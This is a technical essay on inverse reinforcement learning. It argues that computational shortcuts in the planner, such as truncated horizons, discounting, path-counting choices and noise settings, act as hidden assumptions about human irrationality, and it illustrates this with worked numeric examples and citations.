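# Approximate planners as hidden assumptions about human irrationality

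## How a planner enters the inference of goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from a record of what they did. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) trace it to Rudolf Kálmán's 1964 work on control engineering and to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who introduced it to machine learning in 1998. Economists have a parallel tradition of estimating people's preferences from their choices, such as workers' choices between job offers. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) proves that, with suitable scaling, the economists' standard model and a standard machine-learning model are the same. Engineers have applied the method to robots, driving and route recommendation, and Russell and others have proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human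 values.

Every method discussed here relies on a planner, a procedure that predicts how a person with given goals would act. Exact planning is often too slow, so programmers use a faster approximation. That approximation may also be an assumption about how people fall short of rationality.

### States, rewards, policies and planners

A state describes the situation a person is in, and an action is something they can do there. In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans use the example of a program that learns to control a car. The states are the car's possible locations and orientations, and the actions are the control signals. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after the driver acts.

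A reward function represents what a person wants by assigning a number to each state, or to each action in each state. A policy gives the probability that the person will take each action in each state. Knowing one is not enough to infer the other. For example, two drivers who both want to get home quickly may take different roads because one of them plans badly.

A planner links goals to behaviour by taking a reward function and a description of the world and returning a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define it as a function from rewards to policies that encodes all of a person's rationality, irrationality and biases. The definition doesn't require a planner to plan well, so a procedure that always picks the worst action is also a planner.

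The planning horizon is the number of steps ahead over which a planner adds up reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) writes it as a whole number H and includes it with the states, actions and transitions in its description of the world. Other authors use an infinite horizon and multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number below 1, for every step of delay, so that distant rewards count for less.

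### From observed actions to a probability for each goal

More than one reward function can usually explain a record of behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir describe a four-state problem in which a person keeps returning to one state. A high reward on that state would explain the behaviour, but so would a high reward on either of two other states that the person can reach from it. Ramachandran and Amir therefore keep all the candidate reward functions and assign a probability to each.

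The calculation has three parts. The prior is the probability that the modeller gives to each reward function before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood is the probability of the observed actions if a given reward function were the true one. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, yields the posterior, which is the probability of each reward function after the observation:

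P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

A modeller can simply write down the prior, but needs a planner to calculate the likelihood. To say how probable an action is for a person with certain wants, the modeller must first use the planner to work out what such a person would do. Armstrong and Mindermann state formally that the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is undefined without some assumption about which planner the person uses.

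Ramachandran and Amir assumed a person who tries to maximise total reward and mostly succeeds. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The probability of the action is then

P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b open to the person in that state. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. The coefficient α expresses how reliably the person picks the better action: at zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to choosing the best action every time. Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the person's policy stays the same over time, which lets the modeller multiply the probabilities of successive actions together.

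*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) lists several other possible models of behaviour. They include a maximum-entropy model, which gives each whole path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and a model of a person who acts rationally except for occasional lapses. Bayesian inference works with any of them, and only the likelihood changes.

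### A fork in the path

Suppose a person stands at a fork. Turning left gives a snack worth 2 immediately. Turning right leads down a corridor, with no further choices, to a meal worth m after four steps. An observer knows the layout and the snack's worth but not m, which is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The person is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, and rewards are undiscounted, so the delay doesn't reduce the meal's value.

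An exact planner looks all the way down the corridor. It gives the left turn a value of 2 and the right turn a value of m, and the probability of turning left comes out as

P(left) = exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(m)).

If m is 1, the snack is the better prize and the person turns left with probability 0.73. If m is 5, the snack is much worse than the other prize, and the probability falls to 0.05. The observer watches the person make one turn.

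| Worth of the meal | P(left) | P(right) | Prior | Posterior after a left turn | Posterior after a right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| m = 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.78 |

One left turn cuts the probability that the meal is worth 5 from 0.50 to 0.06, because a left turn is about fifteen times as probable under the low value as under the high one. A right turn is weaker evidence, since a person who values the meal at only 1 still turns right about a quarter of the time. If the person comes back and turns left again, the probability that the meal is worth 5 drops to about 0.004.

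Everything the observer learns depends on the two numbers in the P(left) column, and both came from the planner. The person only turned left, and that turn is surprising for someone who values the meal at 5 only because the planner predicts that such a person would nearly always go right.

### Why exact planning is expensive

The observer at the fork ran the planner twice, once for each value of the meal. Realistic problems have far more candidate reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir attach a separate reward to every state. Even if each reward could take only ten values, a problem with 16 states would have 10^16 candidates.

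Bayesian methods usually sample candidate reward functions instead of going through them all. A sampler moves from one candidate to the next and spends more time on the probable ones. In the cycle that Bajgar and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper, the sampler proposes a new reward function, plans forward to find the value of every action under it, and uses those values to compute the likelihood. It may have to repeat the planning step thousands of times. Because a sampler needs only the ratio between two candidates' posterior probabilities, the modeller can skip the difficult calculation that makes the posterior add up to one, but not the planning. Ramachandran and Amir called calculating the action values for a single reward function "an expensive operation", and they designed their sampler to reuse the previous plan while it stayed optimal.

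Each run of the planner is itself a repeated calculation. A common method, value iteration, starts from a rough guess at the value of every action in every state. On each pass, it updates these values by adding an action's immediate reward to the best value available in the state that follows. At the fork, starting from zeros, the first pass changes only the value of the last step of the corridor, and it takes four passes for the meal to affect the values at the fork. Where future rewards are discounted, Kang shows for a softened version of this method that every pass multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor. With a factor of 0.95, a hundred passes leave at most 0.6 per cent of the initial error. With a factor of 0.99, the same precision can take about 510 passes. The planner may therefore have to run longer for a person who gives more weight to the distant future.

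Every pass also has to visit every state, and real problems can have hundreds of millions of states. The road network in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) is one example.

Methods that look for one best reward function, rather than a posterior, face the same obstacle. They typically adjust the reward, recompute the policy, compare it with the observed behaviour and repeat. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes this alternation as a major bottleneck. In the related field of goal recognition, a system must identify which of a list of possible goals a person is pursuing. The direct approach in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) calls the planner twice for each goal, once with the observed actions imposed as a constraint and once without. This takes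 too much computation to be practical when the list is long. The planner may also run out of time on some goal without showing that no plan exists, so the system cannot reliably rank that goal against the others.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes too far in stating that forward planning takes up most of the computation in any method of this kind, because one family of methods avoids most of it by working backwards. Calculating action values from rewards takes a long time, but the reverse takes only one subtraction per action: the value of the action minus the discounted value of what follows. Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 sampler therefore proposes action values and calculates the rewards they imply. Their 2026 method applies the same idea to two Atari games, and they report that it is the first Bayesian method to learn from raw pixels.

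Even so, they call the repeated forward planning "a notorious obstacle", and their method for avoiding it also relies on approximations. It replaces the maximum over several uncertain action values with an approximate formula. By default, it also estimates what follows an action in continuous environments from a single sampled next state. So far, avoiding the planner has not made the likelihood computation exact, at least in large problems.

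### Two faults that look separate

Approximation error, in its ordinary sense, is the gap between the answer a calculation is meant to give and the answer the program returns. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) provide a simple example in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, a small study that models behaviour as Boltzmann-rational on a grid of 100 squares. Their planner stops after 100 passes, whether or not it has settled. With their discount factor of 0.95, the remaining error is slight by Kang's bound, and running the planner for longer would reduce it.

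Steinhardt and Evans call a model of behaviour misspecified when the true model lies outside the family that the modeller considers. In one of their examples, a person walks to a café for a drink, not knowing that it has already closed. A program built on the assumption that the person knew the closing time would infer that they wanted something else, perhaps a walk. More computing power would not help, because the program would make the same wrong inference with an exact planner. The remedy is a better model of what the person knew.

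This fault is common. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe it as a mismatch between the function from rewards to policies that the algorithm assumes and the one that produced the behaviour. They observe that most algorithms assume that people act optimally, are Boltzmann-rational, or maximise a causal entropy objective, which combines reward and randomness. Under all three assumptions, people are optimal apart from some noise. Skalse and Abate expect such models to be wrong in most situations, and they doubt that anyone could build a model entirely without this fault outside very narrow domains.

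The two faults are easy to tell apart at the fork. Suppose the planner returns 0.70 instead of 0.73. This is a small approximation error, since the posterior after a left turn still rounds to 0.06. If the planner is exact but the person did not know about the meal at the end of the corridor, the arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion that they probably do not value the meal is unsupported.

It is natural to treat computation and modelling as separate jobs, one for whoever writes the code and one for whoever studies people. In their introduction, Katupilla and Lakshminath list a "modeling problem" and a "computational problem" as distinct difficulties of the field. The first is that a set of demonstrations may mix people with different wants, and the second is the amount of computation needed to plan for every sample.

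Steinhardt and Evans note in passing that the likelihood of an action is the probability that the optimal policy for the candidate reward function assigns to it, usually with some noise added. Finding that policy is hard, so researchers typically approximate it except in simple cases. The likelihood that multiplies the prior therefore comes from whatever planner the code runs, even when the modeller has written down a different and more exact account of how people behave.

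## Why choosing a planner amounts to a claim about the person

A programmer who replaces an exact planner with a faster one usually means to change only the running time. But the planner also supplies the likelihood, so the replacement changes what the program assumes about the person. The argument has four premises:

1. Given the prior and the observed actions, the posterior depends only on the likelihood.
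2. The implemented planner, which is the one that the code actually runs, supplies the likelihood.
3. Two planners that turn every reward function into the same policy give the same posterior, whatever the modeller's reason for choosing between them.
4. A planner that stops early or adds noise turns reward functions into policies just as some biased person would.

If all four hold, a modeller who takes the shortcut treats the person as having that bias. The program will then favour whatever goals best explain the person's actions, given that bias.

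Most of this follows from the formula for the posterior. Write π_R for the policy that the planner returns for a reward function R. After n observed actions,

P(R | actions) = P(R) × π_R(a₁ | s₁) × … × π_R(aₙ | sₙ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same product over every candidate reward function. The planner enters only through the probabilities π_R(a | s). It makes no difference to the result how the program arrived at them, or whether the programmer wanted to describe a person or to save an hour of computing.

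A planner affects the posterior only through the relative probabilities it gives the observed action under different candidates. If a planner doubles that probability under every candidate, the factor of two cancels when Z divides the product.

### The fork with a shorter horizon

In the earlier example, a person at a fork could turn left for a snack worth 2, or right for a meal four steps away that was worth either 1 or 5. Suppose the programmer now uses a planner that looks two steps ahead and counts nothing beyond. (Starting value iteration from zeros and stopping it after two passes has the same effect.) The meal lies outside the planner's horizon, so the right turn gets a value of 0, and

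P(left) = exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 0.88

for either value of the meal.

| Planner | P(left) if m = 1 | P(left) if m = 5 | Probability that m = 5 after one left turn | After three left turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.0003 |
| Two steps ahead | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the two-step planner, the observer learns nothing about the meal from any number of left or right turns. A psychologist who believed that this person never thinks beyond the second step would write down the same 0.88 and reach the same result. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that how far behaviour can narrow down the reward function depends on the type of agent the modeller assumes.

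Now suppose the person looks only two steps ahead, but the observer's planner is exact. The person turns left with probability 0.88 on every visit, even if they would value the meal at 5, so three left turns in a row have a probability of 0.68. Under the exact planner, each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of the low value by about 15.4. After three turns, the odds are about 3,700 to 1 (15.4³) that the person cares little for the meal.

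The calculation has no approximation error, but the observer still has no grounds for that confidence, because this person's turns carry no information about the meal. An observer who started with the two-step planner and then bought a faster computer to run the exact one would have gone from a justified 50:50 to near-certainty.

For a far-sighted person, the conclusion would be the opposite. Their left turn would be good evidence that the meal is worth little, and the two-step planner would fail to use that evidence. Neither planner is a safe choice without some knowledge of the person.

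### One algorithm in two roles

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2017), in the online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, distinguish two uses for models of decision-making, which are solving practical problems and learning people's preferences. An optimal model suits the first use if a computer can run it in reasonable time, and the second if it fits how people behave. A programmer who shortens the planning horizon of a preference-learning system to make it faster is choosing the model by its running time, when they should be checking whether it fits human behavior.

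The textbook gives the short horizon both roles. One chapter presents it as a fast planning method in which the agent always acts as if the task would end a fixed number of steps later. In a task of 1,000 steps, the agent might choose its first action to maximize reward up to step 5 and its second to maximize reward up to step 6. This usually takes much less computation than a complete plan. The next chapter lists the same cutoff among the unknown facts about a person that an observer might infer, along with their preferences, beliefs and level of noise.

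An example from that chapter shows how much the cutoff can matter. A person chooses repeatedly between an option that always gives chocolate and an untried one. They think the untried option has a 30 per cent chance of always giving champagne, worth 20 to them, and otherwise always gives nothing. The person picks chocolate. If they look only at the next choice, chocolate must be worth more than 6 to them, the average value of the gamble. If they plan perfectly over ten choices, it must be worth more than about 16, because an unlucky try would lose them only one chocolate, while a lucky one would let them choose champagne nine more times.

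Other researchers have also used planning shortcuts as models of people. Shah and colleagues simulated people with limited computing power by giving them a short planning horizon. The Knowledge Gradient rule, which came from operations research, approximates the best choice of what to try next by treating the next choice as the only one that will teach the decision-maker anything. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* compared this rule with people's choices between options with uncertain payoffs. Combined with a forgetful learning rule, it accounted for those choices, trial by trial, better than several earlier models.

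Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, go further and define a person's policy as the output of an approximate procedure with a limited compute budget. The procedures are standard algorithms that stop early, such as breadth-first search in a maze or Monte Carlo tree search in chess. They warn that modellers who treat people's limitations carelessly may attribute differences in behaviour to different intentions when people actually differ in how they work out what to do. This is very close to the argument here, although they are concerned with the person's limits, not those of the modeller's computer.

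Cognitive scientists have a wider programme of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* uses the term for models of effective behaviour that weaken or reject the idealised conditions of perfect rationality. Resource rationality, which Thomas Griffiths and colleagues described in 2015, is the more specific idea that people trade off the reward they get against the computation needed to get it. On this view, a bias may result from an efficient approximation.

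Anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just heard, shows how this could work. Suppose someone hears the number 100, but their evidence, fully considered, supports an estimate of 20. They start from 100 and close a tenth of the remaining gap with each step of thought. If they stop after ten steps, their estimate is about 48. An observer could describe this as a bias towards the number they heard or as an iterative calculation that stopped early, and both descriptions would predict the same answer.

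In the doctoral thesis *Beyond bounded rationality*, Lieder (2018) tries to reverse-engineer human intelligence and, as part of that work, examines the cognitive biases that psychologists began to document in the 1970s. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that research on limited computation could in theory supply priors over human planners, but they expect this to be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

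This work makes it plausible that an approximate planner can describe a person, but it doesn't show that a shortcut chosen for speed describes the person being modeled. Researchers compared the Knowledge Gradient with human choices, whereas a programmer who shortens a planner's horizon to fit a compute limit usually hasn't made that comparison.

### Assumptions that the modeller does not believe

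A programmer might reply that they never said people look only two steps ahead. They believe people plan much further, and they would have used an exact planner if it hadn't required too much computation. It may seem unfair to attribute to them a psychological theory they would reject.

The reply is correct about the programmer's opinions. Their declared model, the one they say they are using, may describe someone with a full view of the future. But the program prints the posterior of an observer who was certain, before seeing any data, that the person looks two steps ahead, and this posterior does not follow from the declared model. A programmer who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the posterior, unless they can show that the shortcut makes little difference.

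Modellers often defend an approximate planner as good enough, but that defence requires evidence about the person. A planner is good enough for reward inference if its predictions are close to what the person would do under each candidate reward function. Showing that the planner is close to the exact solution helps only if the exact solution describes the person well.

The modeller's belief matters more for what they do next. Given a faster computer, the programmer at the fork would lengthen the horizon, whereas a psychologist who had chosen two steps as a theory would keep it. The psychologist would also look for evidence on whether the person plans two steps ahead, perhaps by watching them in a setting where the rewards are already known. The programmer is unlikely to do so, because they think of the horizon as a software setting.

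Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case in another part of the system. Suppose a program learns from a video in which someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. The program needs a classifier to determine what counts as an action. Philosophers and neuroscientists might disagree over whether a reflex reveals anything about the pilot's values, but an off-the-shelf classifier commits the program to an answer. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that choosing any model "makes substantive assumptions about how human values relate to their behavior". Choosing a ready-made planner does the same, even if the programmer chose it because it was already installed.

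Knowing where an assumption came from is still useful. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a planner, and they separated the harm done by the network's inaccuracy from the harm done by assuming the wrong bias. An engineer needs that distinction because a better network would fix only the first. But when the program infers a reward, it uses the network's predictions as they stand, so any mistakes in them become predictions about the person. "Claim" is perhaps too strong a word for something that nobody asserts. "Commitment" is more accurate, because the inferred goals depend on the assumption whether or not anyone meant to make it.

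### Departures from optimality that no human shares

Read weakly, the premise that a shortcut matches some biased person means only that there could be an agent whose policy is the planner's output for every reward function. This is true almost by definition, since any rule for turning rewards into policies counts as a planner. A stronger reading is that the agent has a bias psychologists would recognise in people, which is true of only some shortcuts.

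A short horizon is the most favourable case because it resembles familiar short-sightedness, but even here the match is loose. Someone who halves the value of a reward for every step of delay would treat the distant meal at the fork as worth 0.06 in one case and 0.31 in the other, and would turn left with probability 0.87 and 0.84 respectively. The two-step planner gives 0.88 in both cases. These probabilities are close, but the discounting person's choices depend slightly on the value of the meal, so an observer who saw enough of them could learn something about that value.

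*Human irrationality* (2021) tested this kind of mismatch in simulation. In one condition, a simulated human planned over a short horizon while the robot watching them assumed a steep discount. Another condition swapped the two. The study found that, in general, a robot that got only the type of irrationality right inferred rewards significantly better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A roughly appropriate shortcut may therefore work fairly well, although, according to the study, a robot needs a precise model to use the extra information that irrational behaviour can contain.

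Human behaviour is harder to recognise in a model of random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that calling people noisily rational already assumes "a specific suboptimal planning algorithm". Evans and colleagues use that model in most of their textbook because it is simple, easy to analyse and has been tested by psychologists on human choices. They also say that it describes random errors, such as a bad throw, better than systematic ones. A smoker who has repeatedly tried to quit but still smokes every day, for example, is not behaving randomly.

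Jacob and colleagues describe another way noise differs from human error. In the Boltzmann formula, the probability of an action depends on how good the action is, not on how hard it is to work that out. They imagine someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. In a second maze, the best route to the orange star is no longer but is harder to find, and the person heads for the blue star instead. A Boltzmann-rational person would behave the same way in both mazes, because the values of the routes are the same.

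Some shortcuts match no human trait. A neural network trained to plan may fail on corridors of a certain shape because few of them appeared in its training data. A planner that updates squares from left to right and runs out of time will value rewards on one side of the map more accurately than those on the other. An agent could have exactly these faults, but nobody would propose it as a theory of a driver or a shopper. Choosing such a planner still amounts to a claim about the person, and this is arguably more worrying because the claim is harder to check. A modeller can compare a two-step horizon with experiments on human foresight, but no psychologist has studied a fault that exists only in one piece of software.

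Planning shortcuts also don't cover the full range of human biases, because they introduce only the ones that happen to save computing time. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and then levels off, which leads people to reverse their preferences as a temptation comes closer. Evans and colleagues note that this resembles planning over a short horizon, since both kinds of agent favour near-term rewards and keep revising their plans. The main difference they see is that planning over a short horizon is easy to make fast. A programmer looking for speed would have little reason to use hyperbolic discounting, even though it is common among people.

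### Approximations outside the likelihood

Steinhardt and Evans list three difficulties that lead researchers to approximate in these systems: specifying a prior, computing optimal policies and integrating over reward functions. Only computing policies concerns how the person gets from goals to actions. A simplified prior is an assumption about what people want, and a shortcut in the integration affects how accurately the program carries out its inference.

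A sampler illustrates the last of these. After one left turn at the fork, the exact planner gives a probability of 0.06 that the meal is worth 5. A sampler that makes only 100 independent draws might return 0.04 or 0.09. One could invent a person to fit any answer. If the sampler returned 0.10, for instance, that person would be nine times as likely to turn left when the meal is worth 1 as when it is worth 5. But the next run would require a different person, even though the data and the planner had stayed the same.

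This suggests a test. An error is a model of behaviour if it can be written as a change in the planner's action probabilities that stays the same whatever the prior and the observations. If it varies with the random seed or the number of draws, it is an error in estimating the posterior, and more draws will reduce it.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose a planner estimates the value of each action by simulating a few random futures. Its output varies between calls, which looks like sampling error. But averaging over many calls gives a stable policy that describes someone who imagines a few possible futures and acts on whatever comes to mind. How the sampler uses the estimates determines whether the result reflects this average.

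Simplifying the world is another borderline case. A programmer may delete minor objects from a scene so that the planner runs faster. This changes the predicted probability of each action, so by the test it belongs to the likelihood, and it amounts to assuming that the person ignores those objects too. People do overlook things, but the programmer has fixed in advance which ones. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, instead treat a person's selective attention as a bias to estimate from their behaviour, with everyday driving as an example.

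### Shortcuts that change no choice

A shortcut that leaves every choice probability unchanged adds no assumption about the person, even if it makes the planner's values wrong. At the fork, a planner that looks four steps ahead gives the same choice probabilities as one that looks forty steps ahead, because no reward lies beyond the meal. A planner that overestimates the value of both turns by 10 also gives the same probabilities, because the extra 10 multiplies the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by the same factor, which cancels.

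Planner errors change predictions more easily when the declared model allows for human error. Suppose the planner calculates the meal's value as 4 when it is actually 5. A person who always takes the best action would turn right in either case, so the error doesn't change their predicted choice. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the error raises the predicted probability of turning left from 0.05 to 0.12.

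A planner must also be harmless for every candidate reward function, not only the true one, because the posterior depends on all of them. A shortcut that is harmless in one setting may not be in another. Evans and colleagues describe, for example, an agent that counts all future rewards but assumes it will stop learning after a fixed number of steps. This agent behaves optimally in certain simple problems of repeated choice, so an observer who used it as a planner there would assume nothing beyond optimal behaviour.

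The same agent fails when it has to find a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. It knows of one decent restaurant. Several blocks away are two others, one excellent and one bad, and it doesn't know which is which. An optimal agent would walk over and look inside. But if the walk is longer than the period in which this agent expects to keep learning, it sees no point in going, because it assumes it won't be able to tell the two apart when it arrives. An observer who used this agent as a planner would expect even someone who loves good food to stay away, so they couldn't conclude that a person who stayed away cares little about good food.

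## What common approximations assume about people

Programmers can speed up a planner by making it look fewer steps ahead, sample a few possible futures, improve one plan instead of comparing several, or ignore parts of the environment. Each shortcut amounts to a different assumption about how people plan, and leads to wrong conclusions about people who plan differently.

### A horizon with nothing beyond it

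MacGlashan and Littman, in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (2015), built a method of inverse reinforcement learning around a short planning horizon. Write V(s, h) for the value of being in state s with h steps left to count. If each action has a certain outcome, the planner computes

V(s, h) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ V(s′, h − 1)], with V(s, 0) = 0,

where s′ is the state that follows and γ is the discount factor. The zero is the assumption about the person: whatever lies more than h steps away is worth nothing to them. After every action the planner starts again with the full h steps, so the horizon moves along with the person.

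Planning only a fixed number of steps ahead limits the computation each plan needs, however large the task is. On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, MacGlashan and Littman's program took 1.7 seconds to train with a horizon of six steps and 8.0 seconds with a horizon of 45, which was long enough to find the goal.

This model assumes that a person heads sensibly for anything within range and has no preference among actions when nothing is in range. MacGlashan and Littman note that such a planner behaves randomly until the goal is close enough. This poorly describes a far-sighted person who walks straight to a goal 40 steps away, choosing among four directions at each step. With a horizon of six, the goal is out of range for the first 34 steps. The model assigns each of those steps a probability of one quarter, and all 34 together a probability of less than one in 10^20. Almost any other explanation,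 including that the person enjoys the squares along the way, will fit the walk better than the true one, that the person wants to reach the goal.

Because this person replans after every step, they may also change course. Suppose someone wants one meal. A café worth 2 is three steps up the main street. A restaurant worth 5 is four steps away by a back street, or five by the main street, going two steps up and then three along a side turning. A person who looks three steps ahead sets off for the café, because the restaurant is more than three steps away by either route. At the side turning, the restaurant is only three steps away, so they turn off towards it and reach it by the longer route.

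A person who plans the whole route and prefers shorter walks would take the back street from the start. An observer who assumes the walker is such a person has to find another reason for the detour, such as a dislike of the back street.

### A lower discount factor

Lowering the discount factor also saves time because value iteration converges in fewer passes, but it gives distant rewards less weight. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps 35 per cent of its weight, and one fifty steps away keeps 0.5 per cent.

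This describes a person who is impatient but keeps to their plans. A reward that comes two steps after another loses 19 per cent of its weight relative to the earlier one, however close the two are. No discount factor leads to the detour in the restaurant example. A person with a factor below 0.4 prefers the café and still prefers it at the side turning, while a person with a factor above 0.4 prefers the restaurant and takes the back street at once.

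Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that discounting cannot reproduce the weights of a truncated horizon. Suppose a planner with a truncated horizon gives a reward k steps away the weight w(k), where w(0) is above zero and w(k) is zero from step h onwards. A discounting planner could match these weights only if w(k) = c γ′^k at every step, for some scale c above zero and some factor γ′ between 0 and 1. But c γ′^k is never zero, so the weights differ at every step from h onwards.

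The proof covers only the weights, and planners with different weights can still predict nearly the same choices, as the two-step horizon and the steep discount did at the fork. Their predictions differ more clearly in the restaurant example, but an observer may have to look for a setting like that to see the difference.

Kim and colleagues' own planner adds up reward over h steps and then uses a learned estimate of the value beyond them, so the proposition doesn't fully describe it either. They show that if this estimate were perfect, the horizon would not affect how the planner judges an action on average. Using this planner to model a person assumes that the person thinks a few steps ahead and relies on experience for the rest, which is a much milder assumption than that the person ignores everything beyond step h.

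*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) treats truncation and discounting as interchangeable. It derives its results for discount factors and states that the results apply equally to planning horizons, since both determine how much future rewards count. This may be good enough for studying how many different policies a planner can produce, as the paper does, but it is riskier for interpreting one person's behaviour.

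Suppose a patient person turns down a snack worth 2 for a meal ten steps away. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the meal would have to be worth at least 5.7 to justify the choice, so the observer exaggerates how much the person likes it. If the observer instead assumes a horizon of nine steps, no value of the meal can explain the choice, so the observer must look for something closer that could have attracted the person.

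### The best route or every route

The Boltzmann formula turns the values of actions into probabilities, but those values can include different things. Ramachandran and Amir's version uses the best path that begins with the action. The maximum-entropy model uses every path that begins with it. In the code, the two versions can differ by a single line, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the actions available there:

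- best path: V(s) = max Q(s, a)
- every path: V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

On a road network, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best paths with little computation, whereas counting every path takes many passes over the map. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a trade-off between planners that need little computation and robust planners that need much more. Its own algorithm counts every path for a few steps and only the best path after that.

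The versions disagree even in simple cases. Suppose one route to a destination starts on branch A and two start on branch B, and all three are equally good. The best-path version predicts an even split between the branches, because the best route on each has the same value. The every-path version predicts that a third of travellers take each route, so two thirds take B. If people actually split evenly between the branches, the every-path version can fit their behaviour only by adding log 2, or about 0.69, to the reward for A. An observer might then wrongly infer that A has some extra appeal, such as a pleasant view.

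The every-path version fits someone who picks from a list of whole routes, such as three suggestions on a phone. The best-path version fits someone who compares the best route on each branch and wrongly expects to make no mistakes afterwards. In the model, their choice at the next junction is just as noisy.

The every-path version can also be read as describing someone who likes to keep their options open. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a planner of this type and adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. With α = 1, each action earns an extra −log P(a | s), so unlikely actions earn more. Researchers call a person who maximises the reward plus this bonus soft-optimal. On branch B, the person reaches a second junction and takes each route half the time, which earns them −log(1/2) = 0.69. The noisier the person is, the more the model assumes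 they like open options, so with α = 0.5 the bonus doubles to 1.39.

On a real map, the number of routes can have a large effect. A district three blocks wide and three blocks deep has 20 shortest routes between opposite corners. If a single road of the same length connects the same corners, the every-path version gives the district an advantage of log 20, or about 3.0.

This model also counts routes with loops, so a driver in it might circle a roundabout forever, which no real driver wants to do. If each lap has a reward of −0.1, the possibility of extra laps raises the value of passing through the roundabout by 2.35, and this bonus grows without limit as the reward approaches zero. The Google Maps researchers report that the maximum-entropy method had trouble converging when rewards came close to zero.

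MacGlashan and Littman use a third version. They search for the best reward function by following the slope of the likelihood, but the maximum in the best-path formula doesn't have a well-defined slope everywhere. Like Babeş and colleagues, they replace the maximum with an average of the action values, weighted by the probability that the noisy person takes each action. The change is made for mathematical convenience, but it implies a person who foresees their own mistakes and prefers to avoid places where they might make one.

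Suppose branch A now leads to a single route worth 2, and branch B leads to a junction between a route worth 2 and a route worth 0. With α = 1, the best-path version predicts that 50 per cent of people will take B. The every-path version predicts 53 per cent, because B offers more routes, and the averaging version predicts 44 per cent, because people who take B might then choose the route worth 0. All three versions assume that people choose noisily, and a programmer could pick one without thinking about how people behave.

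### The wrong amount of noise

A modeller must also decide how noisy the person's choices are. MacGlashan and Littman set the coefficient for this noise by hand, although they note that a program could estimate it.

A wrong coefficient can be fairly harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that for a soft-optimal person it only rescales the inferred reward, because the person's choices depend on the product of the coefficient and the reward. If the modeller assumes a coefficient of 1 and the true one is 2, the inferred rewards are twice as large as they should be, but the order of the person's preferences and the ratios between their rewards are still correct.

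Rescaling still leads to a loss if a system acts on the inferred reward with the wrong coefficient, because the system then strikes the wrong balance between reward and randomness. The paper gives an upper limit on this loss that grows with the square of the mismatch, so the limit for a 20 per cent error is four times the limit for a 10 per cent error. More demonstrations do not remove the loss. The result holds only if the rescaled reward stays within the range the method allows.

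The error is more serious when the modeller has already fixed some of the rewards. At the fork, the snack's value is assumed to be 2, so the whole error ends up in the estimate of the meal's value, m. Suppose the person's coefficient is 2, but the observer assumes it is 1 and allows any value for m. If the meal is really worth 1, the log-odds of a left turn are 2 × (2 − 1) = 2. After watching enough turns, the observer solves 2 − m = 2 and concludes that the meal is worth 0. If the meal is really worth 5, the log-odds are −6 and the observer concludes that it is worth 8.

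### A few sampled futures

When chance affects what happens next, an exact planner averages over every possible next state. If there are too many, MacGlashan and Littman suggest drawing a small sample instead. Even then, the work grows quickly with the horizon. With two actions and ten samples of each, looking five steps ahead means simulating 20^5, or 3.2 million, states at the last step alone. Programmers therefore have good reason to keep the sample small.

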